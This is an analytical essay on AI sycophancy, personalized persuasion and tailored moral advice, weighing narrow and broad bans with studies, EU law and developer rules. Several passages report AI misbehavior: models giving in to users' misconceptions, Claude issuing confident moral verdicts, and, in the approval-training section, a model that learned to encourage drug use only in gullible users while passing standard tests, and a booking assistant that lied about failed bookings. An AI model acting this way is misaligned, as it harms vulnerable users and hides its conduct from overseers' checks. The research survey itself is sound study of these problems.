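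Summarizing what a user has said may make an assistant more likely to give in to the user's mistakes. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested five models with three memory systems on invented conversations in which a user expressed a misconception. The models gave in to the misconception more often with a memory system than with the earlier chat itself, and the step that extracts memories substantially increased this effect. One possible reason is that a summary keeps the user's belief but drops the discussion that cast doubt on it.

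Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the effect of a relevant profile from the effect of having any profile. They wrote 3,298 messages for 953 invented users, each designed to get a model to agree with that particular user. They counted only inappropriate agreement, since agreeing with a correct claim isn't sycophantic. Across 14 models, a one-paragraph profile of the correct user raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points, while a profile of somebody very different raised it by 0.35, which could easily be chance. With the correct profile, the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

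So the content of a profile can matter, although its effect shrank when a long conversation came between the profile and the question. Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages that signaled little openness to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of those that signaled a lot. This counts against Klincewicz's hope that an advisor could confront someone like John with the conflict in his views.

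Hu and colleagues tested moral questions separately in their benchmark, *OP-Bench*. It includes 100 questions on value-level sycophancy, their term for taking the user's side in a moral or social dilemma whatever the circumstances. On a scale where 100 is complete resistance, GPT-4o-mini scored 83 without memory and between 43 and 51 with each of four memory systems. Qwen3-32B fell from 94 to between 50 and 60. The questions were deliberately hard, as a language model wrote them from users' profiles and exaggerated the users' values to invite agreement.

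*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), however, found that personalization made nine models more emotionally supportive in moral conflicts like those posted on Reddit, but didn't systematically change how they assigned blame. When users made open-ended requests for personal advice, personalization even made the models less likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

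The findings of the two Reddit-based studies may differ less than they seem to. Jain and colleagues limited answers to 75 words, so a sentence or two of sympathy could have left too little room for criticism. An assistant with more room might comfort the daughter and still tell her that her father's refusal deserves consideration. A model can also receive a user's profile without becoming much more agreeable, as GPT 5.1 and Claude 4.6 Opus did.

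### Answers that follow an identity

An assistant can agree that a user did nothing wrong without knowing anything about her, but it needs to know something about her to mirror opinions she hasn't stated. Jain and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explain policies on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without a student's conversation history. The student then rated how close the explanations came to their own views. On average, the history made no significant difference, but the explanations did move closer to the student's views when the model had guessed those views correctly. With a very accurate guess, students rated the explanations about a quarter to half a point closer on a four-point scale than with no guess.

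Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated users' stated opinions from their political identity. They asked 13 models to comment on short news items, sometimes adding a first-person opinion, a description of the user's political type, or both. The types, which included "Faith and Flag Conservatives" and "Outsider Left", came from a Pew Research Center classification of Americans. Other language models rated each answer from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

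The description alone moved all 13 models' answers toward the politics the models presumably associate with such a user. But the models that responded most to identity tended to respond least to stated opinions (rank correlation −0.76). The table shows the gap between each model's answers for right-leaning and left-leaning users.

| Model | Gap when it had only the user's identity | Gap when it had only a stated opinion |
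|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |

Kimi K2.5 leaned away from the opinions users stated, so a test that used only stated opinions would have made it look independent. But when a user described as a "Committed Conservative" expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still moved about 7 points to the right. An advisor that behaved this way might give the daughter the argument a typical Catholic would want, even after she had said she disagrees with her church.

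Her parish would probably have a weaker effect than these descriptions, which named a political group and summarized its members. The instructions also invited tailoring by telling the models that they were writing for a user with this background, but not to mention the user's group, so any tailoring had to go unacknowledged.

Fu and colleagues think slant based on a user's identity is harder to notice than slant based on the user's opinion. The share of answers that treated one position as the only defensible one was 18% when the model had no information about the user, 30% when it had the user's identity and 38% when it had an opinion. The answers that followed identity looked more balanced than those that followed opinion, although their position had clearly shifted. The researchers didn't test whether human readers noticed.

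### Moral verdicts in real conversations

All of these tests used prepared questions. *Who's in Charge?* looked for harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that they have false beliefs about it, make value judgments that don't reflect their own values, or act against those values. Transcripts rarely reveal what someone really values, so the researchers mainly counted conversations with the potential for disempowerment.

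One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential. For moral judgment, a moderate case was a user who regularly relied on the AI to settle what is right, with requests like "tell me if I'm a good person". A severe case was a user who systematically handed over moral judgment, as in "I only trust your ethical guidance". More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

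The most common kind of severe case, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Severe cases involving moral judgment were rarer, but still appeared in more than 1 in 10,000. Moderate and severe cases of all kinds made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% of those about software.

In many of the moral cases, Claude acted as what the researchers call a moral arbiter. It called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", declared who was right, and told people to leave. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely challenged them. Claude had usually heard only one side, so a confident verdict on the other person was hard to justify even if the user's account was honest.

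The researchers found no confirmed case in which someone's value judgments had become distorted, but their method was very unlikely to find one. It relied on users revealing the harm in the same conversation, for example by expressing regret, and a person who has come to share the AI's judgment has nothing to regret. By contrast, some people who had sent messages that Claude wrote for them came back and said things like "it wasn't me".

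About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. The more vulnerable users seemed, the more often their conversations had the potential to disempower them. People in distress may ask for more verdicts, so this pattern doesn't show that Claude treated them differently. To find out, researchers would have to ask Claude the same question with and without signs of distress.

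### What training on approval can teach

Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Training a model to win such ratings could therefore encourage the behavior that worries the researchers, and the model might learn to use it selectively.

The table uses invented numbers to show why. Suppose 98 of every 100 users approve only of honest answers, and the other two approve only of flattery.

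| How the model behaves | Approval from the 98 | Approval from the two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is honest with everyone | 98 | 0 | 98 |
| It flatters everyone | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| It flatters only the two | 98 | 2 | 100 |

Training for approval favors the last row if anything in the text distinguishes the two groups, even when nobody intends this or realizes that the second group exists.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that a model can learn to give harmful advice only to the users who will approve of it. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on approval from simulated users, some of whom asked a therapy chatbot about urges such as taking drugs. Background descriptions implied that 2% of these users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and these users were simulated to approve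 when the chatbot encouraged their urges. The model learned to encourage them and still gave the other users appropriate advice.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between this model and the original, presumably because the tests contained few of the cues that triggered the behavior. Adding safety examples to the training helped little, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped more but sometimes backfired. In a separate test, a booking assistant learned to lie about failed bookings when trained without the filter, and to talk users out of their trips when trained with it.

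When the researchers had the therapy model write out its reasoning, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Quite often it also showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive people, supposedly for their own benefit. In rare cases it gave harmful motives without mentioning their well-being.

The model was small and the susceptible users were simulated, so the experiment shows what training can do, but not whether any company's training has done it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found partial support for this account in three collections of human ratings that developers use for training. People slightly preferred the more validating of two answers, often when validation was appropriate. This preference varied most on moral questions. When a user's moral claim was wrong, raters in one collection favored the more validating answer by 23.4 percentage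 points, while raters in another favored the less validating answer by 2.3 points.

Companies also use language models to grade answers, which can introduce sycophancy even without user feedback. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading instructions for "supportiveness", the instructions rewarded answers that "validate their views". They chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy and trained a small model on each. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the grader favored the value and 36.9% when it favored the opposite. In *Who's in Charge?*, a grading model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers neither encouraged nor discouraged disempowering ones.

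None of this later work shows a deployed assistant that has learned to single out susceptible users. But the ordinary tests would probably miss such an assistant, since they missed the model Williams and colleagues built.

### Tailoring without an aim

Whether any of this counts as psychological tailoring depends on which information changed the answer, not on whether anyone wanted to persuade. An advisor can fit its answer to the listener even when it is only trying to please her.

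By that standard, much of the sycophancy in these studies isn't psychological tailoring. A model that becomes more agreeable after reading unrelated conversations isn't using information about the user. If a model gives in because the daughter has stated a belief, that is a bad kind of content tailoring. The model treats her belief as a reason to agree with her, when it should examine the belief.

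The identity results do count as tailoring, at least when the user's group is irrelevant to the question, because the model changed its answer according to who was asking. The clearest case is the therapy chatbot, which gave people worse advice because they seemed easy to influence. This is tailoring to a vulnerability, even though no person chose the strategy.

Such a model could also count as manipulative without having intentions. Under Klenk's test, an influence is manipulative if it disregards the listener's reasons, and training rewarded the model for encouraging drug use whether or not the user had any reason to take drugs. *Rethinking Manipulation* suggests that manipulation depends on a system's function. The model could count as manipulative on that view too, since training preserved the encouragement only because it won approval.

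A rule against *trying* to persuade people through their weak points would not cover this chatbot. A rule about what information may change an answer would, and developers could check for violations by changing one detail about the user and comparing the replies. But neither rule would stop an assistant from agreeing with the daughter because she had made clear what she wanted to hear.

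## What a ban would cost

A ban on tailoring would stop some harmful answers, but also some that are better because they are tailored to the person asking. How much good advice it would stop depends on how broad it is. A broad ban would forbid all tailoring and leave advisors with generic arguments. A narrow ban would forbid only psychological tailoring, so an advisor could still fit its arguments to a person's situation, beliefs and objections, and probably to values she states.

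### Advice that is safe for most people

Suppose a boy asks whether he has to tell his father that he is failing at school. "Yes, be honest with him" is good advice for most boys, but a boy whose father beats him could get hurt if he follows it.

In *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much such information improves a model's answers. They collected 14,000 scenarios about health, money, relationships and four other subjects, half from Reddit posts and half invented. Each scenario paired a question with a profile of up to ten facts, such as age, income and emotional state. In one, an anxious 23-year-old asks whether to leave a partner of five years whom they still love. Six models answered with and without the profile. GPT-4o, which was given the profile in both cases, then scored the answers from 1 to 5 for sensitivity to risk, empathy and fit with the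 user's circumstances. The average score was 2.8 without the profile and 4.0 with it, an increase of 43%.

Part of that increase is built into the measure, because a model can hardly fit its answer to circumstances it doesn't know about. GPT-4o's scores agreed closely with human ratings of 350 cases, but the researchers didn't observe what happened to anyone who followed the advice.

When the researchers gave the models one fact at a time, facts about emotional state and mental health improved the answers most. Both are vulnerabilities, but a narrow ban, covering only arguments, would still let a model use them in other ways. If it is told that a user has harmed himself before, for example, it can avoid breezy reassurance and tell him where to get help. The boy's father is violent, which changes what the boy ought to do, so using that fact is content tailoring, and only a broad ban would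 forbid it.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) show how easily a developer could overlook this cost. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for advice about health and money, and had another model rate the answers' safety from 1 to 7. The rating model gave the answers about 5, or "safe", when it knew nothing about the user. It then rated the same answers for particular users, whose profiles came from people with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice. For highly vulnerable users, who combined problems such as debt, isolation and chronic illness, the score fell to about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For users with few such problems, it stayed at 5 or rose to 6.

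In a second experiment, the researchers added up to five facts about the user to each question. For highly vulnerable users, the score rose from 3 to almost 4, which closed only about half of the gap. The facts people said they would be most likely to mention largely matched those that professionals considered most relevant. On health questions, an average of 4.5 of the top five were the same. People can therefore give an advisor much of the information it needs without a stored profile, though the models in this experiment made limited use of it. Kempermann and colleagues didn't check the rating model against human experts, so the direction of these results is more trustworthy than the exact scores.

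An advisor can also learn about a user by asking questions. Wu and colleagues built a system that holds back its answer until it knows enough about the user, which took an average of 2.7 questions. This raised the safety score from 2.86 to 3.77, roughly three-quarters of the gain from a full profile. Most of the improvement came from waiting for more information, while planning which questions to ask added only 0.21 points. A broad ban would make the questions pointless because the advisor couldn't use the replies.

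The problem also affects models that interpret images. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) tested eight, including GPT-5, and found that all gave safer answers when they had the user's background. Without it, they noticed visible hazards but didn't connect them to the user's vulnerabilities. However, stored information can also make answers more dangerous. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that harmless memories led assistants to comply with harmful requests.

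### Correcting a mistaken belief

Generic advice may also fail to correct a mistaken belief because it doesn't address the person's reason for holding it. If a man thinks the moon landing was a hoax because the flag moves in the film, a page about rock samples won't help him much.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, so someone who had been 80% sure might end up about 64% sure. The effect lasted at least two months, and belief in unrelated conspiracy theories fell too.

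In 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, warned readers about problems in the data. The researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset, according to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. They released corrected data that September. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people, and Costello, Pennycook and Rand still find a reduction of about 20% that lasts two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

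A follow-up, *Just the facts*, tested what caused the effect. It assigned 1,297 people to eight versions of the conversation. The effect persisted when the researchers told people that the AI was trying to change their minds, when the AI kept its explanations short, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. It disappeared only when the AI had to argue without counterevidence.

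This shows that evidence was essential, but not how much it mattered that the evidence answered each person's own reasons. In an MIT Sloan article, Pennycook says evidence matters "so long as it is actually related to people's beliefs". That is plausible, but the original experiment compared the debunking conversations with conversations about something else. To measure what tailoring added, the researchers would have needed to compare them with a generic case against the same theory.

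*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* comes closer. In the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, 789 Americans took part in an experiment on conspiracy theories about it. Some had a five-turn conversation with a model that tried to correct their belief, while others read a fact sheet or discussed an irrelevant topic. The corrective conversation reduced belief by 0.38 standard deviations compared with the other two groups combined, so the figure doesn't show how much more effective it was than the fact sheet alone. For comparison, the average attempt to reduce conspiracy beliefs had an effect size of 0.16 in a meta-analysis described in PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*.

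Such corrections can matter outside an experiment. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, notes that rumors about 5G towers spreading the coronavirus led to scores of arson attacks. Many moral mistakes also rest on factual ones, like the daughter's belief that a father who can choose his lunch must be able to decide where to live. Correcting her is content tailoring, which a narrow ban would allow. But there is no settled fact for an advisor to supply about whether her promise still binds her, and these experiments provide little evidence of how effective tailored arguments would be on that question.

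Supporters of a broad ban can point out that the same method also spreads errors. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. Models allowed to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people who heard a model promote the theory trusted AI more than those who heard one argue against it. But telling the models to give only accurate information greatly reduced their ability to promote conspiracies. For factual errors, a rule requiring accuracy therefore looks better than a broad ban, because it would prevent much of the deception while still letting models correct most of the false beliefs they can correct now.

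### Explanations at the right level

Health campaigns have tailored their messages for decades, often to what people already do and believe about their health. In a 2007 meta-analysis, *Does Tailoring Matter?*, Seth Noar, Christina Benac and Melissa Harris combined 57 studies of tailored printed materials with 58,454 participants. The average correlation between tailoring and healthier behavior was .074, equivalent to a Cohen's *d* of about 0.15. If about half of all readers changed their behavior, roughly 7 more people per 100 would do so in the tailored group than in the comparison group. Though small for any one reader, this benefit is considerable when a health service writes to a million people.

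Tutoring has larger effects. Kurt VanLehn's 2011 review, *The Relative Effectiveness of Human Tutoring, Intelligent Tutoring Systems, and Other Tutoring Systems*, compared each kind of tutoring with no tutoring. Human tutors improved learning by 0.79 standard deviations. Software that responded to each step of a student's work improved it by 0.76, and software that responded only to final answers by 0.31. The step-by-step software can tailor its help to what a student understands because it can find the step where the student went wrong.

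Education has its own version of psychological tailoring, the idea that teachers should match lessons to students' "learning styles", for example by giving pictures to visual learners. In *Learning Styles* (2008), a review of the evidence, Harold Pashler and colleagues argued that supporting this idea requires experiments in which one kind of learner does best with one method and another kind with a different one. Tailored persuasion has to meet the same condition. Pashler and colleagues found very few experiments suitable for testing the idea, and several of those contradicted it.

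Judging by this research, people would therefore lose little understanding under a narrow ban but could lose a good deal under a broad one. It is uncertain how much of this applies to moral advice, because a physics tutor can check answers against a key and a moral advisor can't.

### Reaching people through their own values

Some people may accept a moral conclusion only if they can reach it from their own faith or politics. If so, even a narrow ban could have a serious drawback. According to the University of Michigan, the researcher Cruz argues that evidence often fails to persuade people because their beliefs are connected to their groups and emotions. Cruz's team is designing a chatbot that asks people to reflect on a message instead of correcting it.

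That view has some support in the experiments on moral reframing, but factual arguments can also change beliefs tied to identity. In *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories*, 1,224 Americans who believed such a theory either talked with a model that tried to debunk it or were placed in one of two control conditions. The debunking conversations substantially reduced belief in the theory, and people who had disliked Jews became more favorable toward them.

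Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested what an appeal to values adds when an AI talks to Republicans who believe that fraud affected the 2020 presidential election. In the first experiment, with 1,170 people, one version of the AI answered each person's own claim and reasons. A second also had a summary of the person's values and instructions to use them without making this obvious. A third told people that the claim was false, without giving reasons. The table shows how much more the first two versions lowered belief than the third did, on 100-point scales.

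| What the AI used | Belief that fraud changed the result | Certainty about the person's own claim |
|---|---|---|
| The person's claim and reasons | 2.48 points lower | 2.35 points lower |
| The person's claim, reasons and values | 2.01 points lower | 1.36 points lower |

Adding values brought no detectable benefit. Each figure has a margin of error of about 2 points either way, so a modest gain or loss is still possible. In the second experiment, Hopkins and colleagues compared both the reasons and the bare statement with a chat about cats and dogs. The bare statement lowered belief in fraud by 3.34 points, and the reasons lowered it by about as much, 2.79 points. But the reasons also lowered people's certainty about their own claim by 3.08 points, while the bare statement had no effect on it.

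This is the most relevant comparison for a ban because it tests the effect of adding something to content tailoring, not the effect of content tailoring alone. But the experiment concerned a factual claim, and people who disagree about elections may share the values that matter. Someone who thinks children must obey their parents and someone who thinks old people may take their own risks have a more basic disagreement. The AI also had to hide its use of values, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to an advisor that told them which of their values it was using.

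Under a narrow ban, the advisor could still make that open appeal, but only when users state their values. If the daughter mentions her parish only in passing, the advisor couldn't offer her an argument for Catholics, even one that met Rawls's conditions for reasoning from conjecture. But it could ask whether her faith matters to the decision. If she says yes, her religion becomes part of her question and the advisor could make the argument, so the ban would have added only one exchange. Under a broad ban, the advisor couldn't use her reply.

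### The care home under three rules

The difference between the bans is easiest to see in the advice itself. Under a narrow ban, the advisor could write to the daughter:

"Your father has fallen three times at night, and you can't find anyone to sit with him. I'd first ask his doctor whether he can understand this decision. If he can, his refusal should count for much more. If he can't, I think you may move him. When you promised never to move him, he could still manage the stairs. You say loyalty comes first, so I'd look for a home near enough for you to visit every evening."

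She gets an answer to her objection and a way to act on her own values, and her brothers could check every reason the advisor gives. She also learns what would make the advice wrong, which protects her father if he understands more than she thinks. She loses any argument the advisor might have based on her mother's death.

With no ban, the advisor could add, "You told me in March that you blame yourself for your mother dying alone. That may be making this feel more urgent, so don't sign anything tonight." This warning could help her a great deal, especially if she hasn't noticed the connection. But the advisor could also leave out the doctor's assessment and write, "Don't let your father die alone as well." A ban that covered only arguments would forbid this appeal to guilt and still allow the warning.

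A broad ban would reduce the advice to something like this:

"If a parent can understand the decision, you should normally respect their refusal. If they can't, and home has become dangerous, you may override the refusal once you have tried smaller steps, such as an alarm or a night carer. A promise counts, but it may not bind you if circumstances have changed in ways neither of you expected."

Generic advice can still help the daughter, because a careful writer can anticipate common situations and use "if" to cover them. The text can address a promise like hers even though the advisor can't use the fact that she made one. She needn't reveal anything about herself, and critics can examine the same text she reads. However, she has to decide alone which conditions apply to her, perhaps after another night without sleep. If she misjudges whether her father can understand the decision, she will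 follow the wrong advice, and the advisor can't correct her. It also can't reply when she says that her father made her repeat the promise last week.

### How much persuasion would be lost

Supporters of a ban can reasonably reply that if tailoring hardly makes AI more persuasive, an advisor without it will persuade people almost as well. In Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments, removing personalization would have reduced the average persuasive effect by less than 5%. A narrow ban might reduce it even less, because much of the information used to personalize messages was people's stated opinions and reasons, which an advisor could still use. But the experiments didn't test appeals to personality or grief, so the loss of persuasiveness from forbidding those is unknown.

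The reply is weaker for a broad ban, because that would also stop an advisor from responding to what people say. Such responses may partly explain why conversations persuaded people more than short messages did in the same experiments.

A ban could also make advice much less safe for some users even if it made the advice only slightly less persuasive. Suppose one user in twenty is highly vulnerable, and blind advice is two points less safe for each of them on Kempermann and colleagues' scale. The average safety score over all users would fall by only 0.1 points. A developer could easily dismiss that drop, even though the vulnerable users might be the ones who follow advice that harms them.

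The same reply weakens part of the case for banning tailoring, because if tailoring makes arguments only slightly more persuasive, a ban prevents little unwanted persuasion on average. Supporters would then have to argue that a ban protects the few people whom an appeal to guilt would affect strongly, or that such appeals treat people merely as a means even when they fail. But a grieving woman who is easy to pressure may also be the user who most needs an advisor to notice her grief. She would lose much less under a rule against using her grief to win an argument than under a rule against considering it at all.

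## The case for a narrower rule, and whether it could be enforced

Supporters of a ban object most to an advisor that uses the mother's death to win an argument, while opponents most want to keep one that notices the daughter's grief and tells her to sign nothing tonight. A rule that forbade the appeal to guilt but allowed the warning would give both sides most of what they want.

The hard part is wording the rule so that a developer can tell which replies it forbids and someone outside the company can check. The rule could define bad tailoring by the information it uses, its purpose, or its effect on the listener's judgment.

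### Tailoring as an amplifier

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, sort persuasion by how it works. They separate harm caused by the result of persuasion from harm caused by the process. Results are hard to foresee, since advice to count calories may help one person and endanger another who is already underweight. The process is harmful when an AI's output exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade someone's decision-making. Because this definition depends on the output's likely effect, applying it doesn't require showing that the AI intended anything.

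They then rank six mechanisms by the risk that each harms the process.

| Risk | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Higher | Deception and lack of transparency; manipulative strategies, such as stirring up fear or guilt |
| Intermediate | Seeming human; building trust and rapport; changing how choices are presented |
| Lower | Personalization |

Personalization ranks lowest because it can serve good reasoning as easily as bad. If someone has a history of burnout, giving them reasons to take a break is rational persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues even suggest that a speaker may owe it to the listener to fit rational arguments to her. In their view, an argument in technical language that she can't follow is closer to manipulation than to rational persuasion. But personalization also makes the more harmful mechanisms more effective, because someone prone to anxiety is easier to manipulate through fear.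 This suggests a rule that targets the fearmongering itself and treats tailoring as something that makes it worse.

The ranking is less reassuring about psychological tailoring than it looks. El-Sayed and colleagues count both remembering what a user said and adapting to her psychological profile as personalization. Their example of adapting to a profile is frightening highly neurotic people into acting. They also approve of praising a train's speed to a traveler in a hurry and its low emissions to one who worries about the climate. Both reasons are true and relevant. But if an advisor always argues for the train and picks whichever reason will work, the traveler's agreement is weak evidence that the train is the better choice. A rule that banned only manipulative strategies would allow this.

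### Four candidate rules

The table gives one possible wording for each of four narrower rules.

| Name | Wording |
|---|---|
| No-profile rule | "The advisor must not use a user's personality, group identity or vulnerabilities to choose or word an argument." |
| Protection rule | "The advisor may use a user's vulnerabilities only to protect her." |
| Openness rule | "The advisor must not tailor an argument in any way that it could not openly explain to the user." |
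| Comparison rule | "Beside every tailored argument, the advisor must show a generic argument for the same conclusion and the best argument against it." |

**The no-profile rule** states the narrow ban in one sentence, but it fails when a person's identity is relevant to her question. Suppose deaf parents ask whether to give their deaf baby a cochlear implant, a device that provides a sense of sound. Whatever they choose, the child will grow up in a family that signs, and many deaf people regard deafness as a culture rather than a defect. An advisor that ignored these facts would give the parents advice suited to a hearing family. The rule therefore needs an exception for facts that bear on what the user has reason to do.

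That exception moves the dispute to what "bears on" means. An advisor could say the daughter's guilt is relevant because she would suffer terribly if her father died alone. Her suffering matters to what would be best for her, but it doesn't help settle whether her father's refusal binds her. An advisor that mentions her suffering should therefore say which question it is answering.

**The protection rule** would allow the warning to sign nothing tonight. Its weakness is that people often manipulate someone for that person's own good. Suppose a man with a gambling problem asks whether he may borrow from his daughter's college fund for one last bet. He once told the advisor that he was at a casino when his wife died. Replying "You were at the casino that night too" might well stop him, and it would protect him and his daughter. Almost any pressure can be presented as protection, and the therapy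 chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained usually justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

A tighter version would let the advisor protect users "by warning them, slowing them down or pointing them to help, and never by making an argument more persuasive". The advisor could then tell the man that the money is his daughter's, remind him that he finds it hard to stop, and suggest that someone else hold the account. If nothing but the remark about the casino would have stopped him, his daughter loses her money under this rule. An exception for users who ask for such pressure in advance, while calm, would prevent some of these losses without letting the advisor decide when guilt is good for someone.

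**The openness rule** resembles Rawls's conditions for arguing from someone else's beliefs. The word "could" makes it too weak, because a shameless advisor could openly admit that it is playing on the daughter's guilt. To forbid that, the rule has to require the advisor to give some reason for using the information besides its power to persuade. "I'm bringing up your promise because you said it worries you" passes this test.

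Warnings have done little to make tailored messages less persuasive, so the rule would have to work mainly by keeping some arguments out of the reply. The advisor wouldn't have to announce every adjustment. It could write three short sentences for an exhausted woman without telling her that she seems exhausted, as long as it could say so.

**The comparison rule** would show the daughter which sentences are there only because of who she is. It could also make being convinced better evidence that a conclusion is right, undoing some of the damage from tailoring. In the earlier invented example, a tailored argument convinced 85% of listeners when its conclusion was right and 70% when it was wrong, a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Suppose the opposing argument changes the minds of one in ten of those rightly convinced and half of those wrongly convinced. The figures would fall to 76.5% and 35%, and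 the ratio would rise to 2.2, slightly better than the generic argument's 2. If the opposing argument changed the same share of minds in both groups, the ratio would stay at 1.2.

The hard case is the boy who is failing at school and whose father beats him. The advisor should tell him that he doesn't have to confess to his father tonight and should talk to an adult he trusts. The best argument on the other side is that he owes his father honesty, but following it could get him hurt, so the rule would need an exception for immediate danger. The rule also gives one side two arguments and the other side one, and it makes every answer about three times as long, which is hard on the people with the least energy to read. A developer could hide the extra arguments behind a button, but then many users would never see them.

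### What the law covers

*Article 5* of the EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright. A compliance guide, *EU AI Act Prohibited Practices*, lists ten. One ban concerns subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and another the exploitation of vulnerabilities.

The ban on manipulation applies only when several conditions are all met. The system must materially distort someone's behavior by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision. It must lead her to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made. And it must cause significant harm to her or someone else, or be reasonably likely to. The ban can apply even if the company didn't intend any of this.

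The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities also requires significant harm. It covers only vulnerabilities that come from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, as Orrick's *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on the Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains. Grief, loneliness and neuroticism aren't on that list, so an advisor could exploit the daughter's guilt about her mother without breaching this ban.

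The ban on manipulation might still apply. The non-binding *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* give "personalised manipulation" as an example of a manipulative technique. In that example, a system uses someone's data to tailor highly persuasive messages, influencing that person to the point of significant harm. Suppose the advisor's remark about her mother led the daughter to force her father into a care home, even though he fully understood the danger at home. A court might find that he suffered significant harm. If he no longer understood the danger and moving him was the right choice, the same remark would probably be lawful. Most tailored moral advice does no harm that anyone could demonstrate, so the Act will rarely apply to it.

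Telling users about a banned practice doesn't make it legal, according to *EU AI Act Prohibited Practices*. The Act is stricter here than Susser and colleagues' account, under which an openly announced guilt trip isn't manipulation. But *Recital 29*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, makes an exception for medical treatment that follows the law and medical standards, for example with the patient's explicit consent. This is close to the exception the gambler might need. The recital also says that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, don't in themselves count as harmful manipulation.

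The EU has a stricter rule about data, but only for political advertising. Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since October 2025, lets political advertisers target people online with personal data only if those people supplied the data themselves and gave explicit, separate consent to this use. It forbids profiling based on sensitive data such as religion, health, ethnic origin and political opinions, even with consent. This ban is close to a no-profile rule for group identity, and a regulator can apply it without proving harm. The regulation doesn't cover a private conversation about a care home.

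### What developers' own rules cover

OpenAI's most specific rule on tailored persuasion is also about politics. Its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a public description of how its models should behave, forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups. Neither users nor outside developers can switch this rule off. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe revisions of the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026 but mention no change to this rule.

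In one of the Model Spec's examples, a 41-year-old father of two girls who is interested in AI policy plans to vote for Candidate X and tells the model, "Change my view." The model should decline to tailor its persuasion to him and instead offer neutral information on subjects that matter to him, along with the general case for Candidate Y. OpenAI's reason is that if the model complied, anyone could get a targeted message by pretending to be its target. The same trick would work on moral questions. One of the brothers could pose as his sister, describe her guilt and get the sentence most likely to move her.

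For the daughter's own question, other parts of the Model Spec matter more. Models must not steer users toward an agenda of their own, whether by psychological manipulation or by selective emphasis. This rule covers an advisor that secretly favors care homes, but it less clearly covers one that plays on her guilt because she seems to want a push. On moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, models should by default present the considerations without taking a stance, though users and developers can change this.

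The closest match to a no-profile rule is a section on fairness, which tells models to ignore irrelevant details when they help people decide and to apply the same reasoning to similar situations. In OpenAI's example, a proof of the Pythagorean theorem should get the same score whether the student's name is Mike or Maria. The section could cover the daughter's parish, but it mentions only demographic details and protected traits, so it probably doesn't cover her personality or her grief.

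OpenAI also has something like a protection rule for one vulnerability, youth. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes principles for users aged 13 to 17. The models use a young person's age to add safeguards and encourage support from trusted adults.

Askell and Carlsmith explain in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, that the company generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency, and should appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The document adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

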